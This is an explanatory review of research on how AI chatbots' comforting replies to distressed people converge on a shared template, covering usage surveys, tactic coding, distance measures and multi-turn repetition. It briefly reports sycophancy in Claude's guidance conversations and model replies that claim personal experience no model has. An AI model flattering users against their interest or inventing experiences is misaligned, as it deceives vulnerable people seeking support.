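# Homogenization of supportive language when many people seek comfort from the same AI models

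## How many people seek comfort from chatbots, and what does homogenization mean?

Supportive language comforts, encourages or advises someone in difficulty. People get it from friends, relatives, counsellors and strangers on internet forums, and in the past few years they have also got it from chatbots such as ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google). A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that generates text, and a single model may answer many millions of people. Homogenization is a loss of variety. It can mean that replies to different people grow more alike, that different models converge, or that people themselves start to write in the same way. Researchers have documented the similarity of the replies in some detail, but they know far less about how it affects the people who read them.

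An invented example shows how supportive replies can be alike. Someone writes to a chatbot: "My dad died in March and my brother has stopped answering my calls. I can't sleep and I feel like I'm failing everyone." One reply might read: "I'm so sorry. Losing your father and then hearing nothing from your brother is a lot to carry, and it makes sense that you can't sleep. You might send him a short note that asks for nothing back." Another might read: "That sounds incredibly painful. You're grieving your dad while your brother has gone quiet, and anyone would find that exhausting. It could help to write him a letter, even one you never post." A third might read: "My heart goes out to you. With your dad gone and your brother out of reach, feeling that you're failing people is a very natural reaction. Consider talking to a grief counsellor, who can help with the nights as well."

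The three invented replies share almost no phrases, but each expresses sorrow, restates the situation, tells the writer that the reaction is normal and then gives a piece of advice. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) call such moves tactics and list ten: emotional expression, empowerment (uplifting remarks about the person's character and abilities), validation, information, paraphrasing, reappraisal (help in seeing the situation differently), self-disclosure, advice, offers of assistance, and questioning. A cousin might have written, "Mine did that after Mum died. Took him a year. Are you eating?" This gives no advice and uses self-disclosure and questioning, which none of the three replies contains. Most of the model-written replies in the study fit a single order of tactics, close to the order in the invented replies.

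### Counting people and counting conversations

How many people receive such replies depends heavily on what the survey asks. In February 2026, 10% of American adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. Pew's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* puts overall use at only about half of adults, so the 10% is roughly one user in five. Age makes the biggest difference. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* gives 20% for adults under 30, 13% for those aged 30 to 49, 4% for those aged 50 to 64 and 2% for those 65 and older.

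Other surveys have produced figures two or three times as high. Verasight's *Roughly three-quarters have never turned to AI for mental-health support* reports that 22% of 1,519 American adults polled in September 2025 had at some time used an AI tool for mental-health or emotional support. But half of that group, or 11% of the sample, had done so in the past 30 days, which is close to Pew's 10%. Pew asked what people "ever use" chatbots for, and many respondents probably took that as a question about a present habit, so the two surveys likely agree more than their headline figures suggest.

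The 27% in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) is a broader measure, covering both social and emotional uses of AI among adults who use the internet. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a share of nearly a third, but only among adults who already use generative AI. In the same study, almost half of the generative AI users with severe psychological distress turn to it for help, so the most distressed users are the most likely to read whatever language the replies share.

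Estimates for teenagers vary less. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in the autumn of 2025, in which 12% had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot and 16% had used one for casual conversation. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a national survey by the Rithm Project in which the figure was 18% for "personal and relational support", a looser phrase. The research institute RAND has asked adolescents and young adults a similar question twice, so its surveys are the best evidence of a trend. The share who turn to chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from about 13% in early 2025 to 19% in November, according to AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots*.

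Nearly all of this evidence is American. The Korean-language *“I Like You Better Than People”* (Kim Da-un, 2026) reports one exception, a recruitment service's poll of 1,110 young South Korean job seekers. In the poll, 70% had confided a worry to generative AI. Asked where they turn first with a problem, 31% named friends, 26% AI and 18% family. Job seekers are not a national sample and may have more worries than most people, but it is still striking that more of them turn first to AI than to family.

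The companies' own records give much smaller numbers. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classed 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations as "affective", meaning that an emotional or psychological need prompted them. The category covers counselling, coaching, advice about other people, companionship and romantic roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. A later study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), found that in about 6% of conversations, users asked what they should do in a personal matter. Guidance is a different category from affective use, so the two figures don't show that use doubled. More than half of the guidance conversations concerned health or careers, and 12% concerned relationships, which is about 0.7% of all conversations.

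OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations, at a time when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. It sorts messages into asking (49%), doing (40%) and expressing (11%). The expressing category is a poor measure of how many people seek comfort. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines expressing as stating views or feelings without wanting information or action in return. That definition includes play but excludes a message like "my father died, what do I do about my brother?", which counts as asking. The working paper behind the analysis has a narrower topic category, relationships and personal reflection, which accounts for 1.9% of messages.

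Studies that find 10% or more and studies that find 2 or 3% can both be right, because the share of people who seek comfort can be much larger than the share of messages in which they do so. Suppose 100 people each send a chatbot 100 messages in a month, and ten of them each send five messages about a bad week. Then 10% of the people have sought comfort, in 0.5% of the messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is unusual in giving both figures. In a given week, an estimated 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, in 0.03% of messages. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The share of users was therefore five to seven times the share of messages within a single week, and the gap should widen over a month or a year as more people have a bad night. These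 small percentages still represent many people, since 0.15% of 700 million users is about a million.

Homogenization is better measured by counting people than by counting messages. A woman who seeks comfort from a chatbot once, on the night after a funeral, receives whatever form of comfort the model tends to give, even if she has also sent it 300 messages about spreadsheets. Roughly one in ten American adults currently turns to chatbots for comfort regularly, and about one in five has done so at least once, with higher shares among young people.

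### What can be the same, and at what level

The word "homogenization" covers three situations, and each needs its own evidence. One model may give many grieving people much the same reply. Different models may also give similar replies, so that a person who switches from ChatGPT to Claude for a fresh view doesn't get one. And people may come to write alike, because they have read a great deal of comfort written by models or because they send it to each other. This effect on human writing would be the most far-reaching, since it would affect people who never use a chatbot, and it is also the hardest to measure.

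Each kind of sameness can appear at four levels. The lowest is wording. The three replies to the grieving writer would look fairly varied at this level, since a program that counts shared phrases would find few. The second is sentence patterns, the grammatical structures that different words can fill. "You might send", "It could help to write" and "Consider talking" are all soft suggestions, but their grammar differs. The third is meaning. Researchers usually measure it by having a program turn each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists, and then computing how close the lists are. Two of the three replies propose writing to the brother and one proposes a counsellor, so they would look similar but not identical. The highest level is function, or what each passage does for the listener, and the three replies are the same at this level.

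Gueorguieva and colleagues cite earlier work on model-written text at each of these levels: overused words, recurring syntactic templates, a narrow range of content in answers to open questions, and fixed patterns of discourse. Their own contribution is at the level of function, where they label each phrase of a reply with its tactic and then compare the order of the labels.

A result at one level does not necessarily hold at another. A model can replace every word of a reply with a synonym without changing the reply's function. The same words can also serve different functions, as when two friends both write "I'm here for you", one to offer help and the other to politely close the subject. The same set of replies can therefore look varied in a study that counts words and nearly interchangeable in a study of tactics.

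Measuring homogenization also requires a baseline, the similarity to be expected without it. Comforting someone is a conventional act, and people were writing "sorry for your loss" long before computers, so some similarity among replies to the same message is normal. The usual baseline is a set of replies that people wrote to the same messages.

### How a model arrives at a reply

A language model begins as a base model, which its developer trains only to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. This training doesn't make it an assistant. Given the message about the father and the brother, a base model might continue it with a forum comment telling someone else's story, a blunt instruction to get off the internet and sleep, or a second paragraph by the same writer. Its possible continuations are about as varied as the writing it learned from, and many of them are useless or unkind.

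Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model example requests with good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. In preference tuning, the model produces several answers to one request, a judge compares them, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. There are two main methods of preference tuning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a second model to predict the judges' preferences, then adjusts the chatbot to get high scores from that model. Direct preference optimization does not use a second model and adjusts the chatbot directly on the pairs of answers.

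A model can also judge the replies. To improve Claude's advice about relationships, Anthropic had the model write pairs of replies to made-up scenarios, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Human judges often disagree. OpenAI recruited more than 170 clinicians to help with its 2025 changes by writing ideal replies to mental-health messages and rating model replies, among other things. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time, so there is often no single correct reply to a message of distress that a model could be trained to give.

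A trained model writes its reply one word or fragment at a time instead of retrieving a stored one. At each step it scores every possible next word or fragment, turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick one at random. The probability of a candidate $i$ with score $z_i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $T$ is a setting called temperature. A low temperature favours the top candidates, and a high one makes the others more likely. Because the choice is random, the same message sent twice can get differently worded replies.

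Even when a model draws its replies at random, they will vary little if one kind is much more probable than the others. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model opens its reply to a bereaved person with sympathy 50% of the time, a question 30% of the time and practical help 20% of the time. Two people who send the same message will get the same kind of opening with probability $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$. If further training raises sympathy to 90% and leaves 5% for each of the others, that probability becomes $0.9^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.05^2 \approx 0.82$. The model still draws at random, and the wording of the sympathy may vary widely. This concentration on a few likely answers where many would do is called mode collapse, and post-training is the main suspected cause.

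### Poor quality, flattery and decay

Homogenization is a property of a set of replies, so nobody can detect it by reading just one. A set can be homogenized even if every reply in it is decent, as each of the three replies to the grieving writer is. Good quality and homogenization can even have the same cause. *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an argument by the psychologist Mark Thornton. He compares a model's comfort to the average of many people's guesses at a cow's weight, which is closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses. Averaging, Thornton says, "wears off the sharp edges of individual human responses". If he is right, averaging makes the typical reply better and also makes the replies more alike.

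Sycophancy is a different fault from homogenization. It means agreeing with or affirming a user when accuracy or the user's interest calls for something else. A model could be sycophantic without being repetitive if it flattered every user in different words. It could also direct everyone who mentions suicide to a crisis line in the same sentence, which would be uniform but sensible. The measured rates differ too. Anthropic's automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of Claude's guidance conversations, rising to 25% in those about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Validation appeared in roughly nine out of ten of the replies that Gueorguieva and colleagues collected from other models. The comparison is rough because the models and messages were different, but it suggests that most validation is not sycophancy by a standard like Anthropic's. The two faults overlap when a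 model validates by default and the person needed an objection.

Finally, model collapse and mode collapse are easily confused, partly because their names differ by one letter. Model collapse can happen when developers repeatedly train new models on text that earlier models wrote. Rare expressions and unusual cases disappear first, errors accumulate, and after enough generations the output degrades. Mode collapse can appear in one model after one round of post-training, even if people wrote all the training text, and the resulting model may be more fluent and helpful than its base model.

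## Do chatbots' comforting replies follow one template?

To test whether comforting replies share a form, Gueorguieva and colleagues wrote each reply's tactics as a short string of letters, then looked for one pattern that would fit most of the strings. They found one that fits most model-written replies and far fewer human ones. The finding holds up against most of the obvious objections, but the pattern is looser than the word "template" suggests, and the size of the gap between models and people depends heavily on who wrote the human replies.

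### Collecting and coding the replies

Study 1 used 101 Reddit posts in which people sought support with romantic relationships, family and friends, work or school, travel, or their mental health. GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI), Llama 3.1 (Meta) and Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) each replied to every post, producing 303 replies. The researchers told each model that it was "a peer supporter" and asked for an appropriate and empathic reply of 100 to 150 words. For comparison, they hired 27 freelancers with degrees in psychology or a related field, who wrote 290 replies. They asked the freelancers to write as a close friend would and set no length.

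The ten tactics started as a list from psychological research on empathy and social support, which three coders revised as they worked through the replies. "I'm so sorry" counts as emotional expression because it is about the speaker. "That's really hard" is validation, and "You must be terrified" is paraphrasing because it describes the listener's state. "You're not alone" is validation unless the speaker goes on to tell a similar story, which makes it self-disclosure. Each phrase gets at most one label, and neighbouring phrases with the same label count once, so five tips in a row are a single instance of advice.

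All three coders labelled the same 100 replies, half human and half from GPT-4 Turbo, to test their agreement. They scored 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which is respectable for judgements of this kind. They agreed less well about order, with an average of 3.68 changes needed to turn one coder's string into another's when the strings were about 10.6 letters long. Disagreement over a third of the string would ruin a pattern that required an exact sequence, but it does less damage to this one, which treats several tactics as interchangeable. After this test, one coder labelled the remaining replies alone.

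Another 500 people rated the replies for empathy on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them. The human replies averaged 3.71, compared with 4.14 for Llama, 4.18 for GPT-4 Turbo and 4.20 for Qwen. Earlier research found a similar advantage for model replies. Readers who see a few model replies seem to like whatever form those replies share.

Study 2 was much larger. The researchers took 1,000 support-seeking posts from seven Reddit forums and collected 2,962 replies from newer versions of the same models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. (A content filter blocked GPT-4o on 38 posts.) For the human reply to each post, they used the most upvoted comment of at least 100 words. Labeling nearly 4,000 replies by hand would have taken too long, so a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labeled them using the coders' definitions.

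The researchers tested the automatic labelling by comparing it with human labels on the replies from Study 1. Its average F1 score was 0.70, where 1 means finding every instance of a tactic with no false alarms. It did well on offers of assistance (0.91), self-disclosure (0.83) and questions (0.81), and badly on validation (0.59), emotional expression (0.57) and reappraisal (0.45).

### The pattern, letter by letter

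The researchers wrote the template as a regular expression, a formula programmers use to describe strings of characters. Seven of the ten tactics appear in it: X for emotional expression, P for paraphrasing, V for validation, E for empowerment, R for reappraisal, A for advice and I for information. Square brackets stand for any one of the letters inside them. A plus sign means "one or more times", a question mark means "once or not at all", and a caret (^) marks the start of the reply. So `[PV]+` fits P, V, VP, PVPV and so on.

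The shortest version of the template is

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

The reply may open with an expression of feeling, such as "I'm so sorry". It then restates the person's situation, validates their feelings, or alternates between the two. It may add another expression of feeling or a word of praise. After that, it mixes advice, information and more restating.

The longer versions attach more blocks to the end. The next one adds `[VXER]+`, a stretch of validation, feeling, praise and reappraisal. The one after that adds another `[AIP]+`, and each block then appears once more. The longest version is

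`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have failed a nursing exam for the second time, and it replies: "I'm so sorry. You studied for months and missed the pass mark by three points, and that's really hard. You could ask the board for a breakdown of your score. Most boards send one within two weeks. One exam doesn't decide what kind of nurse you'll be. Book the next date when you feel ready."

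"I'm so sorry" is X. The sentence about studying for months is P until "and that's really hard", which is V. Asking the board for a breakdown is A, the remark about two weeks is I, saying that one exam doesn't decide everything is R, and booking the next date is A again. Together, these labels form the string XPVAIRA. The shortest version of the template matches the first five letters, XPVAI. The next version also matches the R, and the one after that matches the whole string.

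Gueorguieva and colleagues measure two kinds of coverage. Coverage across replies is the share of all replies that a pattern fits. Coverage within replies is the average share of a reply's letters that the pattern accounts for, among the replies it fits. In the nursing example, the shortest version covers five of seven letters, or 71%. Shorter patterns fit more replies but account for less of each one. A reply too short to use every block of the longest version still counts as a fit if it ends exactly where a shorter version ends, as the nursing reply does.

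| | Hired writers, Study 1 | Models, Study 1 | Redditors, Study 2 | Models, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that fit the shortest version | 61% | 88–92% | 12% | 62–88% |
| Replies that fit the longest version | 40% | 83–90% | 6% | 60–83% |
| Share of a fitting reply that the shortest version covers | 47% | 50–60% | 45% | 36–55% |
| Share of a fitting reply that the longest version covers | 82% | 85–92% | 90% | 81–91% |

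One of the coded replies is GPT-4 Turbo's answer to someone whose rage over a video game had led to self-harm. It begins "I'm really sorry to hear that", restates the problem and says that passion for a game is understandable. Then it gives six numbered tips: time limits, mindfulness, exercise, positive self-talk, talking to someone trusted, and professional help. The longest version of the template covers 81% of the reply.

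### How strict is the template?

The template is less strict than it looks. The blocks `[AIP]+` and `[VXER]+` together contain all seven letters, so after the opening, alternating the two blocks can match those seven tactics in any order. Only the three tactics with no letter in the template can then break the fit: self-disclosure, a question, or an offer of assistance.

The drop in coverage from the shortest version of the pattern to the longest is the share of replies that opened in the usual way but told a story, asked something or offered help before completing the pattern. In Study 1, the drop was one percentage point for Qwen2.5, which asked questions in 0.9% of its replies, five points for GPT-4 Turbo, which asked them in 5.9%, and seven points for Llama 3.1, which asked them in 10.9%. Coverage of the hired writers' replies dropped by 21 points, from 61% to 40%, so about a third of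 their replies that began like a model's went on to do something that models rarely do.

The template doesn't require advice either. Restating (P) belongs to both `[PV]` and `[AIP]`, so a reply that says sorry, validates and restates (XVP) fits the shortest version. In Study 2, only 55% of Llama 3.3's replies contained advice and 20% contained information, yet 83% fitted the longest version. Even if no reply contained both advice and information, about 9% must have fitted that version with neither.

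The template mainly captures how replies open and the absence of three tactics. In Study 2, the opening accounts for most of the gap between model replies and Reddit comments. The shortest version of the template already fits 62 to 88% of model replies but only 12% of Reddit comments, since a comment that begins with a story, a question or a blunt instruction doesn't match, whatever follows. This is still a substantial regularity. A person who brings the same kind of trouble to any of these models can expect the reply to begin by describing it back and approving their feelings. The evidence that the rest of the reply follows a fixed order is much weaker.

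The researchers found the pattern by reading the Study 1 strings with the help of a search program that favoured good coverage, so it was bound to fit those strings well. Study 2 is a fairer test of whether the pattern was an accident of the first set of replies. Llama's fit to the longest version of the pattern hardly changed between its two generations (85% and 83%), while GPT's fell from 83% to 69% and Qwen's from 90% to 60%. Nearly all of Qwen's fall appears even with the shortest version, so Qwen3 must more often begin its replies differently.

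Labelling errors may also explain some of the drop in template matches in Study 2. The posts, the models and the labelling program all changed between the two studies, and the program was weak at identifying validation and emotional expression, which are central to the template's opening. Mistaking validation for paraphrasing would not affect a match, since `[PV]+` accepts either, but mistaking it for empowerment could make a reply that fits the template fail. Nobody has separated the effect of such errors from a real change in the models.

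### Stories, questions and offers of help

The models use nearly the same tactics in every reply. In Study 1, each model paraphrased in at least 97% of its replies, validated in at least 90% and gave advice in at least 89%. Even so, a single model reply contains about as many different tactics as a human one. The models used between 5.1 and 5.5 different tactics per reply in Study 1, compared with 5.5 for the hired writers. In Study 2, the models used 4.6 to 5.5 and the Redditors 4.3.

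People often use these tactics too. The hired writers paraphrased in 91% of their replies and gave advice in 89%, and the ranking of tactics from most to least common was almost the same for them as for each model (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). The models seem to have made people's most common tactics nearly universal and almost eliminated the less common ones.

None of the 303 model replies in Study 1 contained self-disclosure, compared with 17% of the hired writers' replies and 68% of the Reddit comments in Study 2. A model has no past, so it would have to invent any personal experience it shared. In *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave three models detailed instructions to respond as a peer would to posts by people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. Some of the replies claimed experience that no model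 can have.

Even so, the imitation was partial. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 4.2% of the human caregivers' replies in that study, 1.7% of those from a small Llama model and 0.2% of those from GPT-4o-mini. Goel and colleagues also sorted the caregivers' stories by purpose. Some caregivers used them to warn readers of what was coming, some to show how a family had found its way through the care system, and others to reassure a guilty daughter or husband that the guilt was normal. A reply without a story can therefore lack advice or reassurance that depends on the teller having had the experience. A developer can prompt a model to write in the form of a personal story, but the content would be false.

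Questions are rare in single replies partly because neither a person replying once to a Reddit post nor a model given one turn can count on an answer. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same ten tactics in 322 real conversations in which people sought support from a chatbot. Questions appeared in 25 to 34% of the chatbots' turns, far more often than in the single replies but less often than in a set of conversations between people (42%). Advice appeared in 64 to 89% of the chatbots' turns. The models were old (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2), and they repeated a tactic from one turn to the next about twice as often as people did.

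### Two very different groups of people

The human baseline is the weakest part of the comparison because the hired writers and the Redditors differed from each other far more than successive generations of a model did. Between Study 1 and Study 2, the correlation in how often each tactic appeared was 0.85 to 0.89 within each model family but only 0.37 between the two groups of people. As a result, a model's reply is about twice as likely to fit the longest template as a hired writer's, and roughly ten times as likely as a popular Reddit commenter's.

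Several things pushed the hired writers towards the template. Their training in psychology may have taught them to reflect feelings back first. Their instructions also suggested that they might "identify what the narrator is feeling first", which is close to asking them to open with paraphrasing. Some of them may have used a chatbot. The researchers removed a few replies with obvious signs of pasted text but took no strict measures to prevent chatbot use. Replies from untrained people who weren't given that suggestion about feelings would probably have fitted the template less than 40% of the time.

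The Redditors lean the other way. People who answer a stranger's post often do so because the same thing happened to them, which would explain why two thirds of them told a story. The study also used only the top-rated long comment under each post. Readers may have upvoted it because it was striking, and its author may have seen that earlier commenters had already said sorry. The 6% is therefore best read as a figure for successful Reddit comments. Neither group resembles the most common kind of comforter, a friend who knows the person and sends a few short messages over an evening, and nobody knows how well those messages would fit the template.

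Having more room to write doesn't seem to explain why the people's replies varied more. The models had a word limit and the people had none, but their average lengths were similar. GPT-4 Turbo overran its limit and averaged 234 words, exactly the hired writers' average, and 83% of its replies still fitted the longest version of the template. In Study 2, GPT-4o averaged 179 words and the Redditors 183. Length was one of the most uniform features of GPT-4o's replies, with a standard deviation of 8 words compared with 99 for the Redditors' comments, though the word limit must be partly responsible.

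The coders also dropped prayers and other religious remarks, thanks for sharing, and endearments such as "babe" or "honey", because these tactics were too rare to count. This can't have changed the coverage figures much, since the unlabelled share was under 3% in the first study and under 1% in the second. But it makes the taxonomy poor at capturing how particular groups comfort each other. "Praying for you, honey" and "I'm really sorry to hear that" could easily get the same letter. If this biases the results, it makes human replies look more alike than they are.

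Finally, the comparison is uneven because each model is a single author, whereas the 1,000 Reddit comments presumably came from nearly as many people. One counsellor who answered 1,000 posts might well fall into a routine too. Study 1 could in principle have tested this, because each hired writer produced ten or more replies, but Gueorguieva and colleagues report only pooled results for those replies. The comparison is still the right one for homogenization, because when a thousand people take their troubles to one model instead of a thousand friends, they all get replies shaped by one author's habits.

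### Measuring distance from the average reply

Saha, Jain and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a larger study with a quite different method, *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*. They collected 24,114 posts from 55 mental health forums on Reddit, along with 138,758 replies from community members, then gave the same posts to GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, a small open model. The models received only the post, with no assigned role or word limit, so the results can't be due to the wording of a prompt.

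To measure diversity, the researchers turned each reply into a vector of 300 numbers, averaged the vectors from each source, and computed how far each reply lay from its source's average. They used cosine distance, $1 - \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between a reply's vector and the average. The distance is 0 when the two point the same way. GPT-4 Turbo's replies lay 0.06 from their average and the community's lay 0.13 from theirs, so GPT-4 Turbo's distance was 57% less before rounding. The paper gives the effect size as 0.89 standard deviations in a table and 1.21 in the text, both of which are large.

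Length could account for a good deal of this. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 160 words per reply and the community 77, and averaging more words pulls any text towards the middle. In a toy model where every reply is a random draw of $n$ words from one shared vocabulary, the distance from the average shrinks roughly as $1/n$. Going from 77 words to 160 would then cut the distance by 52% with no loss of variety. The true effect of length may be a good deal smaller, because each real reply sticks to a subject, and doubling its length doesn't remove that subject's influence on the words used. Saha and colleagues adjusted for length in parts of their analysis and acknowledge that it may still influence some measures. Still, the 57% on its own is weaker evidence of homogenization than it seems. So is their finding that GPT-4 Turbo reused words more (33% against 20%), because longer texts repeat more words.

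Rates per word don't have this problem, and they match the results of the tactic coding. "I", "me" and "my" made up 5.8% of the community's words but 1.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's and less than 1% of the other two models'. GPT-4 Turbo's replies used 62% fewer words about the past, contained almost no swearing, and were more formal and polite. These differences fit the idea that community members tell stories and models give guidance.

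The researchers also read 50 posts and their replies closely. GPT-4 Turbo repeatedly made a few standard suggestions, such as consulting a therapist or joining a support group, and it avoided taking sides. When someone asked about experiences with Lexapro, an antidepressant, one community member said that it hadn't worked and another said that it had stopped their hot flashes. The model usually answered such questions by listing benefits and side effects. That is arguably better information than either anecdote, but someone who wanted to know what taking the drug is like would learn more from the two conflicting accounts.

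Although the replies share a structure, they paraphrase the details of each person's trouble. GPT-4 Turbo's replies were closer in meaning to the posts they answered than the community's replies were (0.71 against 0.59 on a similarity scale), and Gueorguieva and colleagues also note that the models' replies refer to what each person wrote.

It is doubtful whether that amounts to responding to the person. A clinical psychologist on Saha's team rated 100 of the AI replies from 1 to 5 and gave them 5.00 for accuracy, but only 2.64 for responsiveness to context and 1.82 for emotional attunement. She was the only judge and a co-author of the paper, and because she rated no human replies, her scores can't show that people would have done better. Her two low scores contrast with the 4.1 or higher that ordinary readers gave the models in the template study. The replies and the questions differed,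 but a professional who reads 100 replies in a row may also notice a formula that someone who reads six does not.

### Newer models and other languages

The latest models in the letter-by-letter coding are GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, from 2024 and early 2025. The closest study to a repeat on newer models is *HEART* (2026), a benchmark of 300 emotional-support dialogues. People from a pool of 12 and sixteen models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote the supporter's next message. The researchers checked how often each of 15 support strategies appeared in the messages.

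Human writers used the different support strategies more evenly than any family of models did. The gap between their most and least used strategies was 60 percentage points, compared with 71 to 80 for the model families. The models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. In the 20 dialogues where the person seeking support was angry or refused help, the human writers more often named the tension or set a boundary, while the models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving they had used in other dialogues.

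So GPT-4o still used a narrow range of tactics, although the difference from people is moderate and *HEART* does not test whether the tactics come in a fixed order. *HEART* isn't fully independent of the template study, since the psychologist Desmond Ong worked on both. The company Hippocratic AI led the project and entered its own model, Polaris 4.0. This calls for caution about the benchmark's quality rankings but matters less for a count of strategies.

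Later in 2026, *One Question, Four Voices* compared ChatGPT and a system called CareGPT with physicians and online peers on questions about Alzheimer's caregiving. The AI replies clustered near the top of the scale on measures of emotional support, and both systems were about one and a half standard deviations more polite than the peers. The replies are alike in scoring near the maximum, but the scale's upper limit can also hide differences between them.

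*Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support for people who had suffered verbal harassment, found that models emphasized "diverse and active coping strategies" more than human supporters did. This seems to conflict with the findings above, but the two are compatible because the study's result concerns variety within a reply, not across replies. The advice to the angry gamer contained six different strategies, more than most friends would think of. If everyone with a temper gets the same six, the advice still doesn't vary from person to person.

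Almost all of this research is in English. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 one emotional-support prompt in English, French, Romanian, Spanish, Italian and German, three times each. The 18 replies had a similar structure in every language: listen actively, don't minimise the feelings, ask directly about self-harm, and suggest professional help. The details differed by language. Only the German replies included a crisis line number. The Italian replies mentioned staying close, and the Spanish ones mentioned *acompañamiento*, the idea of keeping someone company through a hard time.

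A second prompt asked how to honour an elderly relative who had died. The Romanian replies gave more weight to faith and to telling the community, but they never mentioned the *parastas*, the Orthodox memorial service, or *coliva*, the boiled wheat that mourners share. Baluta thought they read like a competent translation of an English template. This suggests that the form may carry over from English, but the evidence is one assessor's judgement of a few replies from a single model. All six languages are also European and have plenty of training text, and there is no such evidence for most of the world's languages.

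## Does the repetition continue through a conversation?

Most studies of comforting replies judge one reply at a time, but a distressed person may keep writing to a chatbot for an hour. Suppose a woman says that her sister hasn't invited her to the wedding. The chatbot replies, "Anyone would be hurt by that. You could write to her," which is a decent answer. She says she did, and the letter came back unopened. The chatbot answers, "It makes sense that this hurts. You could try phoning her. Families often patch things up after a wedding." A rater who saw only the second reply might score it as highly as the first. But the woman has read both, and by the fifth reply of the same kind she may stop feeling that anything is listening.

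Zhan and colleagues measure this repetition as tactic stickiness: the probability that a tactic used in one turn appears again in the same speaker's next turn. For a tactic $T$ and a turn $t$, it is

$$P(T \in \text{turn}_t \mid T \in \text{turn}_{t-1})$$

Suppose the woman now tells the chatbot that she keeps remembering the bedroom she shared with her sister. It replies that she misses the sister she grew up with, that this is natural, and that she could write the memories down. A friend hearing the same story first asks what happened, then says "I'm so sorry. What did the letter say?", and finally talks about not speaking to a brother for two years.

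| Turn | Chatbot's tactics | Friend's tactics |
|---|---|---|
| First | validation, advice | questioning |
| Second | validation, advice, information | emotional expression, questioning |
| Third | paraphrasing, validation, advice | self-disclosure |

The chatbot reuses both of its first-turn tactics in its second turn, and two of its three second-turn tactics in its third. It therefore reuses four out of five, a stickiness of 0.8. The friend asks a question in the first turn and again in the second, but uses neither of the second turn's two tactics in the third, so the friend's stickiness is one out of three, or 0.33.

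### Stickiness in recorded conversations

Zhan and colleagues analysed 322 chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and *SENSE-7* (2025), a study in which people rated a chatbot's empathy turn by turn. A panel of three language models picked out the conversations in which the user wanted emotional support. For comparison, the researchers used 50 conversations with human supporters. A program labelled the tactics in every sentence, and the researchers compared each supporter turn with the one before it.

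| Supporter | Pairs of turns | Overlap in two-word phrases | Similarity in meaning | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 265 | 0.022 | 0.865 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,066 | 0.100 | 0.860 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 228 | 0.089 | 0.858 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 | 103 | 0.119 | 0.860 | 0.50 |

Stickiness is about twice as high for the models as for people, but BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning, is almost the same for both groups and very slightly higher for people. BERTScore is not very informative here because it gives high scores to almost any two passages of ordinary English. Phrase overlap does differ between the groups, by a factor of four or five, so simpler measures can detect some of the repetition. But only the tactic labels can detect advice given again in different words.

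In the comparison set that Zhan and colleagues call human–human, only the supporters were human. The conversations come from *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), in which online workers spent four minutes comforting a language model that played a partner with a workplace problem. This may not have felt very artificial. In a larger experiment on the same platform, reported in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 91% of participants thought their partners' troubles were largely realistic.

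The simulated partner could still have affected which tactics people used. In the larger experiment, the researchers instructed it to act like someone who wants to feel heard and understood. In one of the 50 conversations, a supporter starts to say what helped them, and the partner answers that it is "just looking for someone to really understand". A supporter who hears that will probably try something else. Many WildChat users may instead have asked ChatGPT what to do in message after message, and a supporter who is repeatedly asked for advice will keep giving it.

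The labelling program also seems to miss some informal human comfort. It detected no tactic when one supporter offered company on the couch with television and wine, although this is an offer of assistance. The program was trained on single written replies, 80% of them by models. Missing a tactic in a person's second turn can leave a repetition uncounted, so the true human figure may be somewhat above 0.27.

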